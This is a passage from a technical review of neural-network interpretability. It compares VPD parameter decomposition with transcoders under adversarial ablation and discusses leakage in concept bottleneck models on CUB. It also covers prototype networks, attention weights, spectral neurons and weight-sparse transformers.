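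VPD's clear advantage disappeared when the transcoders also trained on the final output. The best transcoder then raised the loss by 0.18, compared with 0.32 to 0.42 for VPD. However, these transcoders worked only on the kind of input they had trained on. Those trained on clean inputs from the original model raised the loss by 2.9 to 3.5 when they received inputs containing the errors of earlier transcoders, and those trained on inputs with errors did badly on clean ones. VPD's results were similar for both kinds of input.

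This is good evidence that some transcoders learn to compensate for one another's errors instead of reproducing each layer. The comparison somewhat favours VPD, because its training masks random subsets of matrices and so includes situations similar to both settings.

Transcoders also tend to split features as they grow, replacing one general feature with several narrow ones. VPD appears to avoid this. It used between 6,500 and 7,000 parts whether it had half or four times the capacity of the main run, while the number of active transcoder features grew almost in proportion to capacity. In a second test, 57% of the features in a small transcoder had more than one match (a cosine similarity above 0.5) in a larger one, compared with 2.7% of VPD parts. This result is less convincing because many VPD parts probably had no match. In separate VPD runs, the average similarity between a part's write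 direction and its closest counterpart was only 0.48.

That low similarity is also a problem for identifiability. It was 0.28 between complete rank-one parts, compared with 0.01 for untrained parts and 0.81 for ordinary per-layer transcoders. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions. If so, a circuit diagram from one run is one of several possible accounts, even if it passes every ablation test.

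### Six parts or 150

The trade-off between brevity and faithfulness is clearest in explanations of single predictions. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues searched twice for the smallest set of parts that preserves this prediction, once with random and adversarial ablations and once with neither.

| Ablation of the other parts | 150 parts (search with adversary) | 6 parts (search without ablations) |
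|---|---|---|
| By predicted importance | 1.000 | 0.895 |
| Random | 0.999 | 0.969 |
| Adversarial | 0.443 | below 0.0005 |

The entries are the probabilities of "her". The six parts form two readable pathways. One carries the information that the princess is female from "princess" to "lost" through the last attention layer, and the other responds to the verb "lost" and makes a pronoun more likely. Deleting the last part of the first pathway from the original model changes the top prediction to "his", which is causal support for that pathway. The six parts also predict "her" after "The lady lost".

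Yet they don't explain well how the model reaches 0.586. They give "her" a higher probability than the model does because they omit the computations that favour other words. Truncated GPT-J likewise answered better than the original and so failed to describe it. Searching with random ablations produced 14 parts, which also fell below 0.0005 under the adversary. The $A$ and $B$ decomposition similarly passes random tests but fails the adversarial one.

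A second example shows that the small explanations can be wrong about cause and effect. After "< u , v", the model predicts a closing angle bracket with probability 0.547. Deleting the relevant output parts of attention layer 1 from the original model reduces this to 0.015. When Bushnaq and colleagues made the same deletion in the 158-part explanation, the probability stayed near 1 with all the other parts off, which would wrongly suggest that the layer didn't matter. With adversarial masks, the probability fell to 0.021.

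The larger explanations are incomplete. The 150 parts lose about a quarter of the original probability under an adversary that takes only four steps, and Bushnaq and colleagues don't try to explain most of the parts. They believe all 150 probably play some role, since the search would otherwise have dropped them. But the search may have kept some parts only because the adversary could exploit their noise. The number of parts also depends on the penalty for keeping them, so it doesn't measure how many mechanisms the model uses.

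VPD also revealed structure that studies of individual attention heads could miss. One query part and one key part in layer 1 together direct attention to recent tokens in several heads. Deleting the query part sharply reduced attention to nearby tokens, while deleting most other query parts changed little.

As another test, Bushnaq and colleagues edited the model. In an example they describe as cherry-picked, they changed the write direction of one part that is active at the start of emoticons, so that the model would complete them as surprised faces. The edit worked, but a conventional low-rank update trained on 947 examples had fewer side effects.

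### What the parts depend on

The parts and the leftover sum to the weights on every input, but the importance values come from the training text. A part that is never important on the Pile may matter on other kinds of text, and Friedman and colleagues' simplified networks failed in this way. The main measurements also use text from the Pile, so they don't show whether 205 parts would be enough on other kinds of text.

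The decomposition also depends on the method's settings. Bushnaq and colleagues list six that usually need adjusting for a new model, and the weight on importance, the learning rate and the adversary's learning rate need the most work. If the weight on importance is too high, the decomposition collapses, and if it is too low, too many parts are active. The average of 205 parts per token therefore partly reflects the weight they chose.

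The computation required is likely to be a serious obstacle to using VPD on large models. The network that predicts importance has about 540 million parameters, based on the reported dimensions, which is eight times as many as the model it helps to describe. It trained on about 13 billion tokens, compared with 52 billion for the language model. Training it took about twice as much computation as training the language model, by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token and before counting the adversary. Nobody has interpreted this network, so a reader learns which parts matter on an input but not why.

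The labels are also uncertain. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google language model, wrote an eight-word label for each of about 10,000 parts after seeing up to 30 examples of each. Bushnaq and colleagues noticed that some labels missed what a part does. In a separate test, another language model had to spot an example that did not belong with the others. VPD parts did about as well as ordinary transcoder features on this test once the experimenters ignored importance values below 0.1. This shows that a part's examples have something in common, but not that its label is right.

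Bushnaq and colleagues also say that their circuit diagrams don't explain the computation. A diagram uses gradients to estimate how strongly one part influences another on a given input, and gradients can mislead here as they did in APD. The diagram also omits the functions that connect the parts, so the model's output can't be calculated from it alone. VPD tests its parts with the nonlinearities in place, which is an improvement on the SVD of a weight matrix, but it doesn't describe what happens at the nonlinearities.

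### Whether brevity and faithfulness conflict

For a fixed set of parts, the two aims conflict, at least weakly. Marking another part as important takes away some of the adversary's options and adds none, so the worst possible error can't rise. A longer list of important parts is therefore at least as robust as any shorter list it contains.

Changing the parts can improve both. If one keeps $A$ and $B$ but requires robustness, each input needs one part. Keeping $A$ is still enough on $p$, and keeping $B$ is enough on $q$ because the total is then at most 0 whatever the mask of $A$. Replacing $A$ and $B$ with $(2, 0)$ loses no faithfulness, and $q$ then needs no parts while $p$ still needs one. Training can find such replacements, which is much of the case for training the parts instead of taking them from an SVD.

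No one knows how far this can go in a real language model. VPD may fail under longer searches because of weak training. If so, a better adversary could produce parts that are both few and robust. It may also fail because many small computations all affect the output, in which case no short list would be faithful. In the princess example, at least, the explanation short enough to read fails the adversarial test.

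## The record of earlier models built to be interpretable

If explanations short enough to read tend to misdescribe a finished network, one alternative is to build a network that people can read directly. Cynthia Rudin gave the best-known argument for doing so in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019). If a simple model were a completely faithful explanation of a complicated one, it would give the same answers, and nobody would need the complicated one. A less faithful explanation, such as one that is right for 90% of defendants, misdescribes the remaining cases, and the people who rely on it can't tell which those are. Rudin therefore wants high-stakes decisions to be made with models that people can understand without a separate explanation. She also argues that this usually doesn't reduce accuracy when the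 data consist of meaningful quantities, such as a person's age and number of previous arrests.

This is a strong argument against approximations, including truncated SVDs, but a weaker one against exact rewritings such as the eigenvectors of a bilinear layer. Exact rewritings can be useful because they are easier to read than the weights.

Rudin's conclusion also requires the model's structure to be intelligible. A simple form doesn't guarantee this, as Lipton's point about large decision trees and linear models shows. In a neural network, a unit's label also may not match what the unit learned in training. A unit labelled "curved beak" may respond to something else, whereas the "age" column in a table of court records contains ages because someone entered them. Ji and colleagues warn that giving a network explicit slots for its explanations doesn't make their contents meaningful, since they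 may encode spurious correlations.

### Concept bottlenecks and correction by hand

Concept bottleneck models (CBMs) are the most thoroughly tested attempt to put human meanings inside a network. Koh and colleagues gave them their current form in 2020. Each training example has a label $y$, such as a bird's species, and a list of yes-or-no concepts $c$, such as "has red wings". The network has two stages:

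$$\hat c = g(x), \qquad \hat y = f(\hat c).$$

The concept encoder $g$ turns the image $x$ into one score per concept, usually between 0 and 1, and the label predictor $f$ uses only those scores. A person can therefore read the scores behind any answer and correct them. If a radiologist sees a bone spur that $g$ missed, she sets the bone spur score to 1 and $f$ recomputes the diagnosis. Researchers call this an intervention.

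*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways to train the two stages. In independent training, $f$ learns from the true concepts instead of the encoder's scores. In sequential training, the encoder learns first, and $f$ then learns from its scores. Joint training adjusts both at once to minimise $\lambda L_c + L_y$, where $L_c$ is the error on the concepts, $L_y$ is the error on the label, and $\lambda$ is the weight on the concept error. Because the encoder is then also trained to reduce the label error, joint training favours concept scores that carry extra information useful for predicting the label.

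### How a score comes to encode the class

Suppose there are four equally common species and one concept, "red wings", which is true of species A and B and false of C and D. The true concept narrows the answer to two species, so a model that used nothing else would be right half the time. Joint training might instead produce these scores:

| Species | Red wings | Score | Answer | Answer after setting the score to the true value |
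|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 0.9 | A | A |
| B | yes | 0.7 | B | A |
| C | no | 0.3 | C | D |
| D | no | 0.1 | D | D |

Every score is on the correct side of 0.5, so the concept accuracy is 100%. The label accuracy is also 100%, because $f$ can determine the species from the exact score. But the difference between 0.9 and 0.7 is unrelated to the wings. This is called leakage, which means that the score carries information about the answer beyond the concept it is named for. Leakage also makes the correction fail, because an expert who confirms that a bird of species B has red wings and sets the score to 1 changes a right answer into a wrong one.

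Leakage adds little to the concept loss. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the scores in the table have an average concept loss of 0.23 and allow a label loss near zero. Perfect scores of 1 and 0 would have no concept loss, but their label loss would be at least $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Joint training therefore favours leakage whenever $\lambda$ is below about 3. With scores of 0.99, 0.97, 0.03 and 0.01 instead, that threshold rises to about 34, provided that $f$ can use weights large enough to tell such close scores apart.

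Parisini and colleagues define two kinds of leakage using mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Concepts-task leakage is present if a score carries more information about the label than the true concept does. In the example, the score carries 2 bits and the true concept carries 1. Interconcept leakage is present if a score carries more information about another concept than the true concept does. In a small experiment in which the label was "concept 1 or concept 2", a model trained with $\lambda = 0.01$ produced scores for concept 1 that resembled the label more than the concept. Parisini and colleagues report that their measures predict strongly, and better than earlier measures, how models respond to interventions. They trace leakage to incomplete lists of concepts, weak concept supervision, overly expressive concept representations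 and a label predictor of the wrong form.

Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, measure the whole list of scores at once:

$$I(y; \hat c \mid c) = H(y \mid c) - H(y \mid \hat c, c).$$

$H$ is the uncertainty that remains about the label. The measure is how much the scores reduce that uncertainty for someone who already knows the true concepts, which is 1 bit in the example. It is estimated by comparing a classifier trained on the true concepts with one trained on the concepts and scores together. On synthetic data with 30 controlled levels of leakage, the estimates generally rose with the leakage. However, some were negative, which is impossible for the true quantity, and the results depended on the type of classifier. Almost all the tests of the measure have used synthetic data.

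Researchers disagree about whether replacing scores with zeros and ones prevents leakage. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) states that such "hard" concepts leak significantly more than soft ones. Makonnen and colleagues state that they leak less. Both papers cite the same 2021 paper by Mahinpei and colleagues. For any given set of scores, Makonnen and colleagues must be right, because rounding can only discard information. Parisini and colleagues define leakage so that it cannot occur in models that train the stages independently and pass on only zeros and ones.

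*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández Lobato and Ortega, ICLR 2026) describes the general problem. The architecture guarantees that the answer depends only on the concept scores, but it doesn't limit what the scores contain. The standard training objective rewards a score for predicting its concept and doesn't penalise it for carrying other information. The paper proposes adding such a penalty.

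### An audit on photographs of birds

The standard test for these models is CUB, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. For each photograph, one paid annotator recorded which of 312 attributes were present. Koh and colleagues reduced these to 112 concepts and replaced the individual annotations with a majority vote within each species, so every photograph of a species has the same labels. A photograph may therefore have a label for leg colour even if the bird's legs are hidden.

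*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) found that species-level concept labels agree with the original annotations on only about 82% of image–concept pairs, yet models trained on the species-level labels reach about 95% concept accuracy. A model that used only what is visible in each image should not score that high, but one that recognised the species and looked up its attributes could score 100%.

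Saralajew and colleagues then tested how well the concepts alone identify the species. Classifiers given only the true annotations for each photograph were right at most 37.5% of the time. They treat this figure as a reference point, not an upper limit, because the annotations are noisy and an image model may detect gradations that a yes-or-no label omits. Even so, the reported accuracy of concept-based models is commonly above 70%.

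To find where the extra accuracy comes from, they tried to predict the species from only the concept scores of two models, a jointly trained CBM and a concept embedding model (CEM). A CEM learns two vectors for each concept, one for "present" and one for "absent", and uses the score to mix them. Its label predictor takes the mixed vectors as input, and these can hold far more information than the score.

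| Concept labels used in training | Model | Model's own accuracy | Accuracy from scores | Accuracy from rounded scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per photograph | CEM | 67.5% | 52.2% | 38.8% |
| Per photograph | CBM | 58.2% | 57.2% | 52.1% |
| Per species | CEM | 76.9% | 69.7% | 69.5% |
| Per species | CBM | 72.6% | 69.0% | 68.5% |

The CEM's scores don't account for its answers. A classifier using its internal vectors instead recovered accuracy to 68.6% with labels per photograph and 75.0% with labels per species, so the missing information is in the vectors, which users don't see. The CBM's small gaps are less informative. Its label predictor uses only the scores, so the gaps probably reflect differences in how the two classifiers learned. Rounding the CBM's scores removed little information. With labels per photograph, a classifier using the rounded scores still reached 52.1%, well above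 the reference of 37.5%. Rounding scores to zero or one is therefore no safeguard if the encoder has learned to choose those values by species.

When concepts are labeled per species, the measure that Makonnen and colleagues propose would register no leakage. Each species has a unique list of true concepts, so the list determines the species label and $H(y \mid c)$ is zero. The measure can't detect a model that infers "curved beak" from the whole bird, because the concept labels depend only on the species.

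Saralajew and colleagues also varied the size of the image patch from which a model could compute each score. The accuracy recoverable from the scores was 72% with a standard network that uses the whole image, 43% with patches 33 pixels wide, 32% with 17 pixels and 16% with 9 pixels. They conclude that most of the information about species comes from outside the local patch. That is plausible, but the smaller patches also lowered concept accuracy, from 95.8% to 76.2%, so part of the fall may come from a generally weaker model. They acknowledge that changing the network may change more than the patch size. Adding joint training to the 33-pixel model raised the recoverable accuracy from 43% to 55% and cut concept accuracy from 90.4% to 70.6%, which is leakage in the direction the four-species example predicts.

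Local patches make it possible to check where each score comes from. In the 33-pixel model trained on labels assigned to each species, the strongest response fell near the correct part for 80% of head concepts but only 18% of body concepts. The model was mostly predicting the colour of the body from the head, which identifies the species well. With labels assigned to each photograph, the figures were 59% for heads and 46% for bodies, but only 8% for tails and 4% for legs.

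Blurring gave similar evidence about the CEM. When Saralajew and colleagues blurred the part of the bird that a concept describes, the concept's score fell by an average of 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, barely more than when they blurred a random area. The predicted species still changed in 19.4% of cases. A user watching the scores would therefore see little sign that the evidence was gone or that the prediction might change. The study didn't test manual corrections, but correcting the "curved beak" score is unlikely to have the intended effect if that score never depended on the beak.

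### The case for allowing leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that trying to eliminate leakage, the usual response to such findings, is a mistake, though he accepts that leakage can do harm. His argument starts from the fact that lists of concepts are almost never complete. Nobody can reliably classify an animal as a reptile if "scales" is missing from the list, and listing every relevant concept in advance is impossible. When concepts are missing, the image contains information about the label that the listed concepts lack, so $I(y; x \mid c)$ is above zero. A model must either get that information by some route other than the pure concepts or be less accurate. Users rarely accept a large loss of accuracy in return for interpretability, so he concludes that useful models have to leak.

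Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions, sufficiency and localisation. Sufficiency means that the extra part of the representation contains everything about the label that the concepts leave out. Localisation means that what each concept contributes to the label stays in the component that an intervention changes. To encourage both, he adds a loss $L_{\text{int}}$, which is the model's error on the label when every concept is set to its true value. Minimising this loss gives sufficiency under standard assumptions. Localisation is harder to guarantee, but he expects it because neural networks tend to learn simple solutions. If the true concept is always available in one place, using it there is simpler than storing a second copy elsewhere.

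One of his experiments supports this idea. He trained an ordinary network with $L_{\text{int}}$ and no concept loss. During training, he overwrote 22 chosen neurons with the true concepts, as if the neurons were concept scores. The neurons came to predict their concepts with an average score of 80.8%, where chance is 50%, and setting them by hand improved the network's answers.

The main comparison is on CUB with only 22 of the concepts. A model with independently trained stages, which leaks very little, reached 47.6% accuracy. A hybrid model that also had 500 unlabelled activations, trained with $L_{\text{int}}$, reached 73.3%. The two were almost equally good at predicting the concepts, at 93.9% and 93.7% on the same measure, and the hybrid responded better to interventions. Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five largest weights for a species in each model's label predictor. On average,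 4.3 of the five were the same in both models, against 4.5 for two training runs of the non-leaky model and 2.0 for a hybrid trained without $L_{\text{int}}$.

He asks why the first model should count as interpretable and the second should not. If the worry is that users can't reconstruct the whole decision from the concepts, he replies that no model makes this possible when the list of concepts is incomplete. The leaky model gives a partial explanation, as human experts often do. The alternative's explanation is no more complete, and its predictions are much less accurate.

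That reply confuses the label with the model's prediction. An incomplete list of concepts can fully explain why a non-leaky model gave its answer, since that model's second stage uses nothing else, even though the list can't explain why a bird belongs to its species. The hybrid answers at least a quarter of the images differently from the non-leaky model, partly because of 500 activations that its concept scores leave out. The comparison of weights doesn't rule out a large role for these activations, because 500 small weights can together outweigh five large ones. The concepts are therefore a less faithful description of the hybrid's computation than of the non-leaky model's, although the hybrid is the more useful classifier.

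Espinosa Zarlenga is right that much of the case against leakage uses "interpretable" without defining it, and his experiments refute the claim that leakage always prevents correction. He sets aside two safety concerns that he considers legitimate: interventions may stop working when the data change, and leaked information may include shortcuts that don't generalise. The simplified bracket networks also failed on unfamiliar inputs, so good behaviour on the usual test set offers only limited reassurance.

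### When a true correction makes the answer worse

Four months later, Espinosa Zarlenga co-wrote *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026), which proves that the two conditions he had proposed don't guarantee that corrections help. Even if localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds as closely as one likes, replacing predicted concepts with true ones can increase the error by any amount.

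A network with one concept can show the mechanism. The task is to report whether a bird's wings are red, so the label is the concept itself, and half the birds have red wings. The encoder gets the concept wrong on a random 10% of images, but it also outputs an unlabelled value $z$ that is 1 on those images and 0 on the rest. The second stage reverses the concept score whenever $z$ is 1, so the final answer is always right. Both conditions hold, because $z$ gives no information about the label, either on its own or when the true concept is known. If an expert corrects the concept on the images where it is wrong, $z$ is still 1, so the second stage reverses the corrected score and the answer becomes wrong on all of those images.

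Training with $L_{\text{int}}$ would fix this example, because it penalises errors that remain after every concept has been corrected. But people rarely check every concept. With 50 concepts there are $2^{50}$ combinations of corrected and uncorrected scores, and $L_{\text{int}}$ covers only the one in which all 50 are corrected. Verghese and colleagues therefore add a loss, $L_{\text{mono}}$, that samples partly corrected states and penalises any further correction that raises the error.

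They tested this on CUB with 80 different sets of 50 concepts, correcting each model's concepts in 512 random orders. With $L_{\text{int}}$ alone, correcting all the concepts slightly reduced the average loss, but in 91.2% of the orders the loss rose above its starting value at least once. Adding $L_{\text{mono}}$ reduced this to 51.4% and cut the average worst increase in loss from 0.0054 to 0.0004. Task accuracy stayed at about 78%. Such increases were more common when the concepts explained less about the species.

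The 91.2% sounds worse than it is, because it counts any increase in the average loss, however small. But the average can also hide harm when an expert corrects one patient's record, since a correction that helps on average can still make that patient's prediction worse. The study also made corrections in random order, whereas a person would choose which concepts to check. Still, it shows that agreement after a full correction is little evidence about the partly corrected states, which are the ones people would use. Bushnaq and colleagues allowed every combination of ablations in VPD for much the same reason.

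### Prototypes and attention weights

Prototype networks explain their classifications with examples instead of named concepts. ProtoPNet, which Chen, Rudin and colleagues introduced in 2019, compares patches of a new image with patches from the training images and adds up the similarities as evidence for each class. For a photo of a bird, the explanation is that parts of it look like parts of birds in the training images. The sum is exactly what the network computes, but the similarities are between internal vectors, so patches that score as similar may not look alike to a person.

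In *This Looks Like That... Does It?* (2021), Hoffmann and colleagues found that deliberately crafted changes to an image, and even ordinary JPEG compression, could lead ProtoPNet to match patches that don't look alike to a person. Saralajew and colleagues note that a location in a deep layer need not correspond to the same location in the image, so the highlighted patch may not be the source of the match. Prototypes avoid the work of annotation by leaving readers to interpret them, and readers can easily get the meaning wrong.

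The dispute over attention weights was about what exact coefficients mean. In *Attention Is Not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace showed that in several text classifiers the weights often agreed poorly with other measures of which words mattered, and that very different weights could leave the prediction almost unchanged. They argued that if two incompatible sets of weights give the same answer, neither is the reason for it.

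Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year in *Attention Is Not Not Explanation*. They objected that attention weights are not free to vary, because training fits them together with the rest of the network, and that altering them for one input at a time gives the experimenter too much freedom. For what they considered a fair test, they trained a whole model to use different weights and give the same answers. The alternative weights were less useful than the originals for guiding a simpler model. They also pointed out that a second explanation doesn't make the first one false, and that the dispute depends on whether "explanation" means a plausible account or a faithful one.

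The reply weakens the argument from alternative weights but doesn't establish that attention is faithful. Ji and colleagues still list attention among the self-interpretable designs. The only constraint they give is that the weights are non-negative and sum to one. This lets the weights be read as shares but doesn't ensure that they are shares of importance. For example, a transformer head may give most of its weight to a token and copy almost nothing from it.

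### A neuron with guaranteed limits

Some newer designs promise less and can prove more of it. Shtoff (2026), in *The spectral neuron*, proposes a model for tables of data in which each input feature has a symmetric matrix where a linear model would have a single coefficient:

$$f(x) = \lambda_k\Big(A_0 + \sum_i x_i A_i\Big).$$

The model adds up the matrices and outputs the $k$-th smallest eigenvalue of the sum. For any input, including unfamiliar ones, changing feature $i$ by $\delta$ changes the output by at most $|\delta|\,\|A_i\|$, where $\|A_i\|$ is the largest absolute eigenvalue of $A_i$. If $A_i$ has no negative eigenvalues, the output never falls as $x_i$ rises. This is useful when, for example, a model of an auction must never predict that a higher bid is less likely to win. Both guarantees hold without anyone having to interpret the model's internals.

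Shtoff also suggests describing the matrices to an insurance regulator as "latent skills" for avoiding a claim, with each entry concerning a pair of difficulties. He concedes that this analogy is imprecise because the skills aren't unique. Take two features with

$$A_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

and $A_0 = 0$. The larger eigenvalue is $\sqrt{x_1^2 + x_2^2}$. On the "skills" reading, feature 1 acts on two separate difficulties and feature 2 on their combination. Rotating the basis by 45 degrees turns $A_1$ into $-A_2$ and $A_2$ into $A_1$, so the two descriptions change places while every prediction stays the same. The limits on influence survive the rotation, since both matrices still have norm 1. The skills don't, so they are a feature of the notation and not of the model.

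Shtoff compared the guaranteed limits with actual changes in the output on HIGGS, a set of 11 million simulated particle collisions, and found that the actual changes became a smaller fraction of the limits as the matrices grew. This weakens his claim that a larger spectral neuron is no harder to reason about, because a limit far above the actual change gives little information about it. If the eigenvalue isn't repeated, the eigenvectors give a feature's exact influence at any one input, but only for small changes around that input. The model was slightly less accurate on HIGGS than neural networks with two or more hidden layers. On Criteo, a set of 45.8 million online advertising records, its accuracy was close to that of a standard method for such data.

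### Transformers with most of their weights removed

*Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* (Gao and colleagues, OpenAI, November 2025) describes language models built to be readable by connecting each unit to only a few others. For a simple task, such as closing a string in computer code with the right kind of quotation mark, the researchers removed units until only a small circuit that could still do the task remained. They held each removed unit at its average activation instead of setting it to zero. The circuits were much smaller than those in ordinary transformers of similar ability, and people could follow some of them step by step.

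Anyone can verify which connections exist in a sparse model by checking which weights are zero. A circuit is a further claim, because it depends on how the researchers removed everything else. The LessWrong replication found signs of unfaithfulness in circuits, and VPD's six-part explanation of "The princess lost", which is the same kind of claim, failed. Sparse weights leave fewer paths to check, but researchers still have to check them.

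Gao and colleagues found that making the weights sparser produced simpler circuits but less capable models. Larger models improved this trade-off, but keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights remained difficult.

### The designs side by side

Each of these designs describes some part of its computation exactly, and its failures tend to begin where people attach a meaning to that part. Low-rank and bilinear descriptions fit the same pattern, except that a low-rank description is an approximation, and its error is known only for the matrix it approximates. Concept bottlenecks are the only family in which people fix the meanings before training, and the CUB results show that this does little to constrain what the scores depend on. The accuracy losses in the table come from different tasks, so they aren't comparable.

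| Family | What is exact | Who supplies the meaning | How it fails | Accuracy cost | Largest scale shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept bottlenecks | The answer depends only on the scores, unless the design adds vectors or extra activations | Annotators, before training | Scores carry other information or depend on the wrong part of the image | 48% against 73% on CUB with 22 concepts, if almost nothing leaks | 11,788 photographs, 200 species |
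| Prototype networks | The class score is a sum of similarities | The reader, by comparing patches | The network's similarity differs from a person's | Small on bird photographs | 200 species |
| Attention weights | The coefficients of each average | The reader, by treating weight as importance | Other weights can give nearly the same answer | None, as attention is standard | Current language models |
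| Spectral neuron | Upper limits on each feature's influence | The data's column names; the reader, for "skills" | Limits loosen as matrices grow; skills change with the basis | Slight on HIGGS | 45.8 million records |
| Weight-sparse transformers | Which connections exist | The reader, by tracing circuits | The circuit may not match the whole model | Sparser models are weaker | Tens of millions of nonzero weights |
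| Low-rank descriptions | The error for each matrix | The reader, from top words or examples | They drop weak directions that matter on new inputs | None for the original; the proxy may do worse or better | 7 billion parameters, truncated but not explained |
| Bilinear layers | Each layer's output as a sum of squares | The reader, or features from an SAE | Single terms may mean nothing alone | From almost none to about 6% more training data | 335 million parameters analysed |
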